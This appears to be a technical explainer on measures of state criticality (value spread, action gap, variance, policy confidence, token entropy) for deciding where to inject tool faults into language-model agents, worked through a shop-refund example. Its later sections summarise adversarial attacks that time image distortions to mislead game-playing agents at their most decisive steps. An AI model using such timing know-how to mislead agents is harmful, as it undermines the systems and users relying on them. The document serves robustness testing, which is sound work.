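# Measures of state criticality for placing faults at the decisive steps of AI agents

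## What makes a step decisive

State criticality is how much the outcome of a task depends on what happens at one point in it. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A program that plays the video game Pong can move its paddle up or down at every instant. The choice hardly matters while the ball is far away, because the program has plenty of time to correct a bad move. When the ball is close to the paddle, a wrong move can lose the point, as *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

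Researchers have used measures of criticality to decide when a learner should receive advice and when a human supervisor should watch closely. The same measures may help developers of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment service. Developers sometimes make those tools malfunction on purpose, a practice called fault injection, to see how the agent copes or to train it to cope better. A fault is of little use at a step where nothing depends on the agent's response, so developers need a way to find the steps where a lot depends on it.

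### A refund in eight steps

Suppose an agent handles support tickets for a shop. Maria Lopez writes that one of the two lamps she bought arrived broken, and she wants her money back. The lamps cost $40 each. The shop refunds the full price of damaged goods if the customer complains within 30 days. Maria is writing on day 20, so the right refund is $40.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
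|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the ticket | The complaint and Maria's name, but no order number |
| 2 | Finds the customer | A customer record |
| 3 | Finds the order | The items, prices and date |
| 4 | Checks the policy | The text of the returns policy |
| 5 | Computes the amount | Nothing: the agent works out the sum in its own text |
| 6 | Issues the refund | A confirmation from the payment service |
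| 7 | Emails the customer | A notice that the message went out |
| 8 | Closes the ticket | The ticket's new status |

An action is anything the agent does, and an observation is a reply from a tool. The state is the situation in which the agent has to act. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions and observations in one run. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a state. In a language-model agent, that rule is a neural network. The agent usually picks its words with some randomness, so two runs on the same ticket can go differently.

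The return is the total reward that a run earns. Here it is 1 if the right customer gets the right sum and an email about it and the ticket ends up closed, and 0 otherwise. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Because the return is either 1 or 0, the action value is the probability of success. Suppose the agent has read the returns policy and is about to write down a sum. If writing "$40" leads to success in 95 runs out of 100 and writing "$80" leads to success in only 5, because the agent seldom catches the mistake later, the action values are 0.95 and 0.05.

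### Why the place of a fault matters

A fault is a deliberate error in what the environment returns or does. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) lists timeouts, rate limits, truncated responses and stale data, among others. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) includes a worse one, in which a tool reports success although the change the agent requested never took place. In the refund example, the payment service would confirm a $40 payment that never left the shop's account.

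There are good reasons to use few faults per run when testing or training an agent. Breaking every tool call would mostly show that the task had become impossible, and even two or three faults in the same run make it hard to tell which one changed the result. An agent trained with constant faults would also be preparing for conditions unlike those it will work in. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) uses exactly one fault per run.

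When a run gets only one fault, much of what we can learn from it depends on where the fault is placed. Gupta places faults at random, giving every tool call some probability of a fault. Kraishan injects the fault at the first suitable call from a certain step onward, with that step set by the length of the task. Neither method accounts for how much depends on the step where the fault lands. In the eight-step refund run, a random draw picks any given step one time in eight. Real trajectories can have dozens or hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes failures in which only one early decision introduces the fatal error. Random placement will usually miss such a step.

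The problem of identifying decisive steps predates language-model agents. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) considers a teacher program that can advise a learning program only a fixed number of times. Torrey and Taylor observed that at some points in a game any move will do, while at others the choice of move can decide whether the player wins or loses. The teacher should save its advice for the points where the choice matters.

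### Four questions behind one word

People use "critical" for at least four different properties of a step, and the refund run shows how much these can differ.

**Does the choice of action matter here?** *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) defines criticality as the extent to which the choice of action in a state influences the expected return. In its example, where a lifeguard throws a life ring matters little while nobody is in trouble, but a great deal once somebody is drowning. In the refund run, step 5 scores high because the agent can write $40 or $80 there, and the later steps copy whatever it wrote. Step 6 also scores high, since the agent could still enter the wrong sum. Step 2 scores low because the agent tries another search after one that finds nobody.

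Whether a step is decisive depends on the agent. An agent that always rechecks its arithmetic before paying would catch the $80, so a slip at step 5 would barely reduce its chance of success. Spielberg and Azaria make the same point about basketball, where an opening for a three-point shot is less critical for a novice, who will probably miss anyway, than for a professional. Value spread and action gap, two measures that work directly on action values, quantify how decisive a step is in this sense.

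**Do all successful routes pass here?** Maria's ticket has no order number. The agent can find her order through her customer record or by searching recent lamp orders by date, so it can avoid step 2, but every successful route includes step 3 because the payment service can't issue a refund without an order. The state in which the agent has identified the order is therefore a bottleneck, a state that most or all routes from one part of the task to another must pass through. Researchers look for bottlenecks to divide long tasks into subgoals. McGovern and Barto (2001) find subgoals by looking for what several paths to a solution have in common.

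A mistake at a bottleneck can be harmless. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, object that methods for finding bottlenecks may pick out states where an agent can take a wrong turn and then go back. Their own test maze has a single gap between two cliffs, and a fall ends the game, so the bottleneck is also where the choice matters most. If walls replaced the cliffs, the gap would still be the only way through, but a wrong move there would do almost no harm. Step 3 of the refund resembles the maze with walls, because opening the wrong order does no damage as long as the agent notices and goes back.

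**Can anyone undo what the agent does here?** An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state of the world afterwards, or if doing so would take prohibitive effort or expense. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) proposes a way for reinforcement-learning agents to learn which actions are irreversible. In the refund run, the payment and the email are the actions that might be irreversible. Much depends on the sum from step 5, but it is only text until step 6, and the agent can easily revise it before then. Nobody can unsend the email, but a dozen different wordings would serve Maria equally well, so the choice among them matters little.

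Even at a single step, some mistakes are easier to repair than others. If the agent pays $20 instead of $40, a second payment of $20 corrects the mistake. If it pays $80, the shop has to ask Maria to send $40 back. The correct payment is just as final as a wrong one, so irreversibility alone doesn't indicate that a mistake is likely.

**Did this step account for the result of this particular run?** Somebody asks this question after the run has ended. Suppose the shop has two customers named Maria Lopez, and the agent, searching by name, opened the wrong record at step 2. This mistake is usually harmless, because the other Maria has no lamp order and the agent turns back. In this run, however, she had bought two lamps in the same month. The agent carried out every later step competently, but on the wrong account, and paid her $40.

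Step 2 was the decisive error as *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it. The test is whether the failure would become a success if the mistaken action were replaced with a correct one, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps free to adjust. A run may contain many mistakes that do not pass this test. If several do pass, the earliest counts as the decisive error, a convention that *CORRECT* (2025) also follows. A step that hardly matters on average can therefore decide a single run, and an agent can get through a dangerous step without trouble and then fail over something trivial.

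A serious objection to the test is that failures on complex tasks often come from several errors together, as Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*. If the agent had also misread the returns policy, correcting only the customer would still have left Maria with the wrong sum, and correcting only the sum would still have sent it to the wrong person. Neither step would pass the test, although both contributed to the failure. Yeh and colleagues therefore use a weaker test, which requires that the action was an error given what came before it, that no later step corrected it, and that it contributed to the failure. This covers joint causes, but somebody must judge what "contributed" means, which the stricter test is at least an attempt to settle by changing one thing.

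The strict test also applies to successful runs, where a step is decisive if a different action there, with no other interference, would have made the run fail. This version is often more useful for fault injection, because testers tend to start from tasks the agent can do. For example, He and colleagues inject a fault into a task only after the same agent has solved it without one.

### Would a fault here change what the agent does?

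All four questions concern the agent's actions or the states they lead to. The faults considered here change the environment or what it reports, rather than replacing an action, so they can affect the agent's conduct only through what it then sees. Step 5 shows why this requires a fifth question. The choice of action matters greatly there, but the agent works out the sum in its own text, so there is no tool reply for the tester to corrupt. To produce a wrong sum, the tester must corrupt an earlier reply used in the calculation, such as the price at step 3 or the returns policy at step 4. An outdated policy page that allows only half the price after 14 days would reduce Maria's $40 to $20 without triggering any error message.

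Many faults change nothing. Some never fire. Kraishan remarks that a fault on a tool the agent never calls "is not a fault at all", and a fault in the customer search would not fire in any run where the agent goes straight to the list of lamp orders. Others fire, but the agent doesn't use the false information. He and colleagues call the event missing from such runs "dependent use", meaning a message, tool call or handoff whose content depends on the fact in question. Looking the fact up does not count by itself. If the agent's instructions already contain the current returns policy, the agent may fetch the outdated page at step 4 and still calculate from its instructions.

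Other faults change the agent's next action but not the result. Kraishan distinguishes loud failures, which show the agent an explicit error, from quiet ones, which return a well-formed but wrong value. A timeout at step 4 is loud. The agent will probably call the tool again, and if the timeout happens only once, it gets the page and pays Maria $40 as before. If the tool stays down, the agent needs another plan. Because a fault's duration affects what the agent must do, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) control both persistence and fault type in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. A single timeout is worth injecting to test whether the agent retries, but it cannot show whether the agent checks what it reads.

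Torrey and Taylor encountered a similar problem with advice. Advice has an effect only where the student was about to make a mistake, so a teacher that picks the most important states will still waste some of its advice budget on moves the student would have got right. Similarly, a step can be very important and still be a poor place for a fault if the fault would not change what the agent does.

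### A transcript compared with a game

Karino and colleagues' maze has 121 positions and four possible moves. A program can visit the same position repeatedly, try each move there, and learn the value of each. Many measures of criticality similarly rely on a state that recurs and a list of actions to compare.

A language-model agent offers neither in a convenient form. It works from a transcript of the user's request and every action and observation so far. The transcript grows with each step, and the same one almost never occurs twice except in a deliberate rerun. The actions are free text, so at step 7 nobody can list all the emails the agent might write to Maria, let alone try each one to find the best and worst.

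The transcript is also an incomplete record. He and colleagues distinguish the history that the model can see from the state of the environment, which the model can learn about only by querying it. Suppose the payment service confirms the $40 but never sends it. Up to that point, the transcript can match that of a successful run word for word, and only checking the payment record would reveal the difference. The agent should now email Maria if the money was sent, but should first retry the payment if it wasn't.

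## Value spread and action gap

Several measures of criticality directly compare the values of the actions in a state. The refund agent writes free text and has no fixed list of actions, but to make the measures easier to follow, suppose it chooses among three actions at each step and a tester knows the chance of success after each one. At step 3 it can find Maria's order through her customer record, search recent lamp orders by date, or open the latest lamp order without checking the name. At step 6 it can pay $40 at once, pay $20 twice, or pay $80.

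| | Step 3: find the order | Step 6: issue the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | 0.80 (customer record) | 0.95 (pay $40) |
| Second-best action | 0.78 (search by date) | 0.93 (pay $20 twice) |
| Worst action | 0.60 (latest lamp order) | 0.00 (pay $80) |
| Action gap | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Value spread | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Variance | 0.008 | 0.196 |

The value spread is the highest action value minus the lowest, or max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a). The action gap is the highest value minus the second-highest. The variance is the average squared distance of the action values from their mean, with every action weighted equally. At step 3, the three action values have a mean of about 0.727 and a variance of about 0.008.

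The two steps are equally critical by action gap. The refund is almost five times as critical as the search by value spread, and about 24 times as critical by variance. The ratio is larger for variance mainly because variance squares the differences. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about five times as large at the refund (step 6) as at the search.

If the agent would have taken the best action and takes another instead, it loses at least the gap and at most the spread. This loss is between 0.02 and 0.20 at step 3 and between 0.02 and 0.95 at step 6, depending on which other action the agent takes.

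### How the list of actions changes the score

All three measures depend on which actions are listed. If the payment service didn't allow split payments, "pay $20 twice" would disappear from step 6 and the action gap would jump from 0.02 to 0.95, even though the step would be no more dangerous. A small gap may only mean that there are two good ways to do the same thing.

Variance can be low despite a disastrous action if the agent has many other options. Suppose the agent had 99 equally good ways to pay $40 and one way to pay $80. The variance would fall to about 0.009, roughly what it is at step 3, although the disastrous action is still available. Spielberg and Azaria give the example of a car on an empty, straight road. Most actions, such as changing speed or turning the wheel slightly, have no meaningful effect, so the variance is low, but a sharp turn would crash the car into a wall.

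Their suggested remedy is to weight each action by the probability that the agent takes it. Criticality then depends on the agent's skill, which is reasonable but can work against a tester placing faults. If the refund agent pays $40 at once in 97% of runs, splits the payment in 2% and pays $80 in 1%, the weighted variance at step 6 is only about 0.009. The score is low because the agent usually behaves well there, but a fault might change that behavior.

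Value spread uses only the highest and lowest action values, so duplicates and harmless alternatives don't affect it. Absurd actions, however, can inflate it. At step 3 the agent could also close the ticket without answering Maria. This action has a value of 0 and would raise the spread from 0.20 to 0.80. An agent can do something ruinous at nearly every step, so a spread taken over all possible actions would almost always be high.

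### Where the measures come from

Farahmand introduced the action gap in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) to explain why a learning program often acts almost perfectly while its estimates of the action values are still far off. In a state with two actions, the program still picks the better one if each estimate is wrong by less than half the gap between their values. If the gap is so small that the errors reverse the order of the estimates, choosing the worse action loses very little value.

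Farahmand proved a bound on performance loss that shrinks faster with value error when states with small action gaps are rare. The theorem assumes that the probability of meeting a state with a nonzero gap of at most t is no more than c·t^ζ, where c and ζ (zeta) are constants of the task. If the largest error in the estimated values is ε, the performance loss is at most a constant times ε^(1+ζ). With ζ = 0, the assumption imposes no restriction, and halving the error halves the bound. With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. In a simulated walk along a chain of 500 states, the error shrank roughly as 0.95^k after k rounds of computation, while the loss shrank roughly as 0.95^(1.85k).

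The proof covers only two actions, and Farahmand left larger action sets for later work. With two actions, the gap and the spread are the same number, and the variance is a quarter of its square, so all three measures rank states identically. The rankings can differ only when there are three or more actions. Best minus second-best is the natural way to extend the gap when measuring how accurate the estimates must be for the agent to choose well, but it is a poor measure of how badly a wrong choice could turn out.

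Value spread is the older idea. Torrey and Taylor credit it to a 1996 thesis by Clouse, who used it to approximate a learner's confidence. They instead used it to measure how important a state is, computing it from the values of a fully trained teacher, and let the teacher give advice only where the spread exceeded a threshold. In Pac-Man, the teacher could advise 1,000 times, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Students learned slightly but consistently faster when teachers saved their advice for important states than when they gave it all at the beginning.

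The gain from advising only in important states was modest, and it was not statistically significant for some teacher-student pairs. Torrey and Taylor also tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the most effective one, which makes the method look better. A larger improvement came from advising only when the state was important and the student was about to make a mistake, which requires knowing the student's intended action as well as the value spread.

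### Variance as the part of the outcome that the choice explains

Karino and colleagues derive the variance from a question about uncertainty: how much less uncertain is the outcome once the agent has chosen its action? The return differs between runs partly because the agent chooses different actions in this state and partly because of chance and later decisions. To isolate the effect of the choice, they take the total variance of the return and subtract the average variance that remains when the action is fixed:

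Var[return | s] − average over a of Var[return | s,a] = Var over a of Q(s,a)

They call the result state importance, and they treat all actions as equally likely when computing it.

The subtraction distinguishes step 6 of the refund task from step 3, where the outcome is nearly as uncertain. If the agent picked an action at random at step 6, it would succeed in about 63% of runs. The variance of a success-or-failure outcome is the chance of success times the chance of failure, which is about 0.234 here. The choice of action accounts for 0.196 of that, or 84%. A random pick at step 3 leads to success in about 73% of runs, which gives a variance of 0.199, but the choice accounts for only 0.008 of that, or 4%. The rest comes from what happens later.

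Karino and colleagues used the measure to decide when a learning program should exploit (take the best action it knows) and when it should explore (try others). They marked the 10% of states with the highest variance as critical and had the program exploit there with a probability of 0.95. Elsewhere it explored more than usual, so that the overall amount of exploration stayed about the same as in the standard method.

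In the cliff maze with its single safe gap, the variance was highest at the gap. Over 100 runs of each method, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450. In the video game Breakout, the program also scored higher than the standard method from the 50,000th step of training to the end at two million. It marked states as critical when the player had to move the paddle towards the ball or lose it, but not when the paddle was already certain to hit the ball. A fault placed at the moment when something visibly happens may therefore come after the decision that caused it.

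Their third task, a simulated walking robot, has a continuous range of actions, so they estimated the variance from 1,000 random samples. They compared the program that exploited at high-variance states with one that exploited just as often but without regard to the state. The first program overtook the second after about 740,000 steps and stayed ahead, so the difference came from where they exploited.

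This is good evidence that the variance finds states where the choice of action matters, but only the maze has an obvious right answer to check it against. The 10% cutoff is also relative, so someone who used it to place faults would find "critical" steps even in a task that had none. Karino and colleagues acknowledge that their method brings no benefit in such tasks.

### From spread to the cost of a fault

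The spread becomes more useful once it is connected to what a fault does. Let p(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a at a step when nothing is wrong, and q(a) the probability when there is a fault. If the fault changes these probabilities and nothing else, the expected loss is

loss = Σ (p(a) − q(a)) Q(s,a), summed over the actions.

The total variation distance between p and q is half the sum of the absolute differences |p(a) − q(a)|. It equals the amount of probability that the fault moves from some actions to others. Each portion of that probability leaves an action worth at most the highest value and arrives at one worth at least the lowest, so moving it can cost no more than the spread. Therefore

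loss ≤ total variation distance × value spread.

The two sides are equal when the fault moves probability only from the best action to the worst.

The bound is most useful for ruling steps out. If the spread at a step is 0.02, a fault that affects only the choice made there can't lower the chance of success by more than 0.02. A high spread, however, doesn't guarantee a large loss. A fault at step 6 might move 0.60 of the probability from paying $40 at once to paying $20 twice. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.57, but the two actions differ in their chance of success by only 0.02, so the actual loss is 0.60 × 0.02, or 0.012.

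Ranking steps by spread alone can therefore put the fault in the wrong place. Suppose a false notice at the search step (step 3) that customer records are out of date moves 0.60 of the probability from the customer record to the unchecked latest order. The loss is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. At the refund step (step 6), the agent sticks firmly to the sum it has worked out, so a fault moves only 0.05 of the probability from paying $40 to paying $80, and the loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The fault at step 3 causes about two and a half times the loss, even though step 6 has almost five times the spread. The fault at step 6 would have to move about 0.13 of the probability to cause the same loss.

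A tester who wants the most damaging fault needs to estimate both how much is at stake in the choice and how far the fault shifts it.

To exclude absurd actions, a tester can replace the lowest value in the spread with the lowest value among actions that the available faults might plausibly provoke. A misleading search result may get the agent to open the wrong order, but it is unlikely to make the agent close the ticket without answering it. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar restriction in studying attackers who slightly distort what a program observes. Its worst-case calculation includes only the actions that some permitted distortion could make the program take.

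### Faults that stay in the transcript

The bound assumes that the agent continues after the step as though the fault had never happened. This is often false for a language-model agent, because the faulty reply stays in the transcript and the agent rereads it at every later step.

Suppose the order record at step 3 gives the price of a lamp as $20 instead of $40. The agent next checks the returns policy, as it would have with the correct price. The fault has not changed the action probabilities at that step, so the bound puts the loss at zero. But the agent then calculates and pays a $20 refund, which makes it fail the task.

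To include this damage, let Q′(s,a) be the value of an action when the fault stays in the transcript or in the environment. The full loss is

Σ (p(a) − q(a)) Q(s,a) + Σ q(a) (Q(s,a) − Q′(s,a)).

The first sum is the value lost by making a different choice at the current step, and the spread limits only this sum. The second is the value lost through the fault's effects at later steps. If the wrong price lowers the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.05, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.75.

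When a fault corrupts only what the agent reads and leaves the world unchanged, the total loss also breaks down by step. At each step on the misled agent's path, each action's probability may differ from what it would have been had the agent read the true reply. The step's contribution is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the action's value for an agent that knows the truth. The total loss is the expected sum of the contributions along the path, and each step contributes at most the shift in its action probabilities times the spread of its action values. In the example, the loss comes from step 5, where the agent works out the sum. A tester should therefore look at the spread at the step where the agent uses the false information, which may be well after the step where the information arrives.

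This breakdown doesn't work if the fault changes the environment, because the original action values no longer apply. An example is a payment service that confirms a $40 payment it never sent.

Liang and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that check the safety of each action separately. In their example, two routes home earn the same reward when nobody interferes, but one runs close to a bomb. A small push on that route is fatal, even though each step along it looked safe. Their method estimates the return an agent would get if an attacker could mislead it at every future step. This estimate is too pessimistic for a test with one fault per run, but it includes harm that appears only later.

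### Measuring the loss with random actions

A tester can also disturb the agent and measure how much worse it does, rather than calculate the loss from action values. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, by Grushin and colleagues, defines true criticality as the expected drop in return when the agent takes n random actions in a row from a given moment and then goes back to its policy. For n = 1, this is the loss from the earlier formula with every action equally likely under q. If the refund agent otherwise always takes the best action, a single random action lowers its expected return by 0.073 at step 3 and 0.323 at step 6.

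They chose this definition over variance because variance can rank states in the wrong order. Their example compares two states with 21 actions each. In the first, the agent's choice earns 100 points and the other 20 actions each lose 100. In the second, the actions are worth −100, −90 and so on up to 100. Taking a random action instead of the best one lowers the reward by an average of about 190 points in the first state and 100 in the second, but variance ranks the second state higher, at about 3,667 against 1,814. The value spread is 200 in both states, so it doesn't distinguish them. The action gap, the least informative measure for the refund, ranks them correctly here, at 200 and 10.

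Measuring true criticality takes a lot of computing, because each estimate requires restoring a moment in the game and playing on from it many times. Grushin and colleagues needed about a week on one machine for two Atari games, with two trained agents per game. They therefore used quicker measures as proxies. For agents trained with APE-X, which learns action values, the proxy was the value spread. For agents trained with A3C, which outputs action probabilities, it was the difference between the largest and smallest log probabilities, a measure of the policy's preferences.

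The relation between proxy and true criticality was noisy, and in Pong true criticality didn't always rise with the proxy. To allow for this, both were measured at 1,000 moments for each agent and used to estimate how high the true loss might be for a given proxy score. The resulting safety margin is the number of random actions an agent can take with about 95% confidence that its expected loss will stay within a chosen tolerance. On 200 held-out moments, the loss stayed within the estimated limit at least 93% of the time for every agent and every number of random actions.

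A safety margin such as "two wrong moves before you lose a point" is easier to understand than a raw spread of 200, which means little to somebody who doesn't know the game. In Beamrider, a shooting game, the margins also shrank before the agent lost a life. With a tolerance of one unit of reward, the APE-X agent's margin was 2 actions just before a loss, compared with 4.7 on average.

Over 100 games, 22% of the APE-X agent's losses came just after a moment whose spread was in the top 5%. The figure would be about 5% if losses were unrelated to the spread, so the spread does help predict losses, but it missed more than three-quarters of them. For the A3C agent, whose spread was calculated from log probabilities, the figure was 47%. This doesn't establish that log probabilities are the better measure, because the two agents had also learned in different ways. Grushin and colleagues suggest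 that supervising the top 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the A3C agent's losses. That is optimistic, since a warning one step before a loss may come too late to avoid it.

Their definition has a limitation that also affects fault injection. If the agent is already doing badly, random actions do little further harm, so true criticality is low. Suppose the refund agent misreads a certain kind of returns policy nearly every time. Disturbing it at that step will hardly change the success rate, even though that is where its runs go wrong. A low measured loss can therefore mean either that the step is safe or that the agent was already likely to fail.

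### Errors in learned action values

In practice a program has to learn its action values, and errors in them especially affect the spread because it depends on the value of the worst action, which a competent program seldom takes and so has little recent experience of. Training may never correct these errors because, by Farahmand's argument about the gap, the program acts well as long as it rates the best action highest, however wrong its values for the worst actions are. Grushin and colleagues considered replacing the agent's action with the one it rated worst, and found that this could underestimate criticality because the lowest-rated action was not always bad.

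Random error also inflates the spread. Suppose three actions all succeed 80% of the time, so the true spread is zero. With 20 runs of each action, the highest and lowest estimates will still differ by about 0.15 on average. With ten actions, the average difference is more than 0.25, so steps with many options will tend to look critical even when the options are equally good. Small gaps are even harder to measure. Distinguishing 0.80 from 0.78 with reasonable confidence takes more than 3,000 runs of each action, whereas a handful is enough to detect the difference between 0.95 and 0.00 at the refund step.

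Spielberg and Azaria's experiments with Pong give some evidence of how much these errors matter. They compared a criticality score written by a human with one learned from action values. The human score was zero while the ball moved away and rose steadily as it approached. The learned score was the variance of the action values in the current state, divided by the largest variance seen so far. Each score was used to set how far ahead a learning program looked when it updated its estimates. With the human score, the program matched its computer opponent after about 3,500 games, roughly twice as fast as a standard method. It did less well with the learned score, which was correctly higher when the ball was approaching but separated important moments from unimportant ones less sharply.

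Learned values are least reliable early in training. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, argue that a program that uses its own estimates to decide when to ask for advice will therefore ask at the wrong times during this period. When they multiplied the program's uncertainty by a human's criticality score, it learned Pong faster than with uncertainty alone. The evidence is limited to one game and five runs per method. Still, a person who knows that payments matter more than searches can give a partly trained network information it lacks.

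### Scores that change during training

An accurate score may become inaccurate as the agent changes, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. For example, once the refund agent learns to recheck its arithmetic, the true spread at step 5 shrinks.

Scores can also fall while the danger remains. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues trained programs on a version of the cliff maze with continuous positions and computed the variance of the action values at regular intervals. The variance around the narrow gap rose and later faded in programs whose exploration declined on a fixed schedule, although the cliffs hadn't moved and the programs still reached the goal. Programs that adjusted their exploration to their recent rewards performed about equally well but kept the high variance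 at the gap.

The same pattern appeared in a driving simulator, in four hand-made traffic situations with little room for error. Under the fixed schedule, the variance rose for about 1,000 episodes and then fell in all four situations, even as rewards kept improving. Under the adaptive schedule, it stayed high in three of the four. A developer watching only the rewards would not have noticed any difference.

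It is less clear why the scores fade. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues rule out the number of visits, since both kinds of program passed through the gap about 6,000 times. They suggest that a program needs the right variety of experience in a critical state. However, in the maze the programs that forgot spread their actions more evenly, including the moves that led over the cliff, while the others mostly moved left and right, so the forgetting is hard to attribute to a simple lack of experience with fatal moves. With five programs per schedule, the study gives stronger evidence that the scores can fade than it does for any explanation. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues also caution that a high variance may reflect the network's uncertainty about the values rather than a state where the choice matters.

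A developer who trains an agent on injected faults therefore can't compute the scores once and keep using them. When the spread at a step falls, the agent may have learned to recover from a wrong action there, or the network may now underestimate how much the wrong action reduces the return. The developer can tell which by forcing the wrong action in a few runs and checking whether the agent recovers.

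## The policy's own confidence as a signal

Value spread and action gap require action values, which many agents never estimate. But every policy has action probabilities, and a developer who runs the model can read them each time the agent acts. Researchers studying attacks on game-playing programs used these probabilities to decide when an attack would do the most damage.

### Attacking when the program is confident

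An attacker can trick a program that plays a video game from the screen by changing the pixels slightly. Early attacks did this at every time step. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to attack at only a few steps, because constant tampering is easier to detect. A game of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose which steps to attack, far too many to compare, so they used a simple score:

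c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The attacker acts whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β, so a lower β means more attacks. Each attack distorts the image so that the policy picks the action that was least likely before the distortion.

The idea is that a well-trained program has a strong preference among actions only when the wrong one would lead to a much worse result. In Pong, for example, the preference is strong only when the ball is near the paddle.

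Lin and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games, with programs trained by A3C, which outputs action probabilities, and DQN, which outputs action values. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the programs' reward as much as attacking every step.

Lin and colleagues don't compare their attack with one at a random quarter of the steps, so this result doesn't show how much the timing contributed. Kos and Song (2017) make a closer comparison in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, though only in Pong. Their attacker distorted a frame when the program's estimate of the state's value, the return it expected from then on, was above 1.4. This attack distorted about 120 frames per game and did much more damage than distorting every tenth frame, or about 125 per game, so the timing mattered.

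Kos and Song chose this rule to disrupt the program when it was close to a reward. But a state value measures how well things are going, and it can be high even when the choice of action matters little. In the refund task, the state value is highest near the end, once the agent has paid and emailed Maria and only has to close the ticket. Their rule would favor a fault there, although the agent has little left to get wrong.

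Whether the timed attack beats attacks spread evenly over the game depends on the game. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two using a measure that rewards doing damage with few attacks. With each of three ways of distorting the image, the timed attack did better in Pong, Seaquest and Boxing and worse in Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby. They object that its threshold has to be set by hand and that its score ignores the long-term effects of an attack. They also trained an attacker to choose its own moments, which did best or tied for best in 14 of 15 comparisons, but they had trained it to maximize the same measure they used to judge it.

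### How temperature changes the score

A DQN program has no action probabilities, so Lin and colleagues converted its action values into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(a) = e^(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(s,b)/T), with the sum taken over all actions b

T is the temperature. A low T gives nearly all the probability to the best action, and a high T makes the actions almost equally likely. Lin and colleagues set T to 1, but the score depends heavily on this choice. The table shows their score for the refund example, where the action values were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60 for finding the order (step 3) and 0.95, 0.93 and 0.00 for issuing the refund (step 6).

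| Temperature | Score at step 3 | Score at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of β = 0.4, the attacker would choose neither step at T = 1 but both at T = 0.1, although the task is the same. Reward scale matters in the same way. If a successful refund counted as 100 points instead of 1, T = 1 would give the scores in the bottom row.

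At high temperatures the score is nearly proportional to the value spread, so the refund scores almost five times as high as the search. At low temperatures it depends mainly on the action gap, which is 0.02 at both steps. If searching by date succeeded 75% of the time instead of 78%, the search would score 0.99 at T = 0.01, higher than the refund.

Log probabilities avoid part of this problem. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) includes a theorem that the action probabilities and action values of an optimal policy are related by a softmax. In that case,

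ln p(best) − ln p(worst) = (max Q − min Q) / T.

At T = 0.1, the log probabilities differ by 2 at step 3 and by 9.5 at step 6, which is the same ratio as between the value spreads. This supports Grushin and colleagues' use of log probabilities for A3C programs. But the ratio holds only if both states have the same temperature, and real policies are rarely optimal. The method also fails for a policy that always takes the best action, because the probabilities are then 1 and 0 whether the wrong action is slightly or much worse.

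### High-entropy tokens as forks

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the next token is:

H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary

The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% had one above 0.672. The most uncertain tokens, which Wang and colleagues call "forking tokens", were often words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait". The most certain tokens mostly completed a word, a formula or a piece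 of code.

They tested how much these tokens matter by changing the temperature separately for tokens above the 0.672 threshold (the forks) and tokens below it. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt the model's results more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense.

They also trained models by reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 55.8% when it learned from all tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way, but it did much worse when trained on only the other 80%.

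These results seem to contradict the timed attack, since Lin and colleagues attack where the program is most confident and Wang and colleagues find that the tokens where the model is least confident matter most. The two studies differ in what changes the action. Lin and colleagues' attacker forces the program to take an action it had rated as unlikely, and the program's confidence is a proxy for how much that hurts performance. Wang and colleagues let the model pick its own tokens, and the entropy indicates where its picks are likely to vary.

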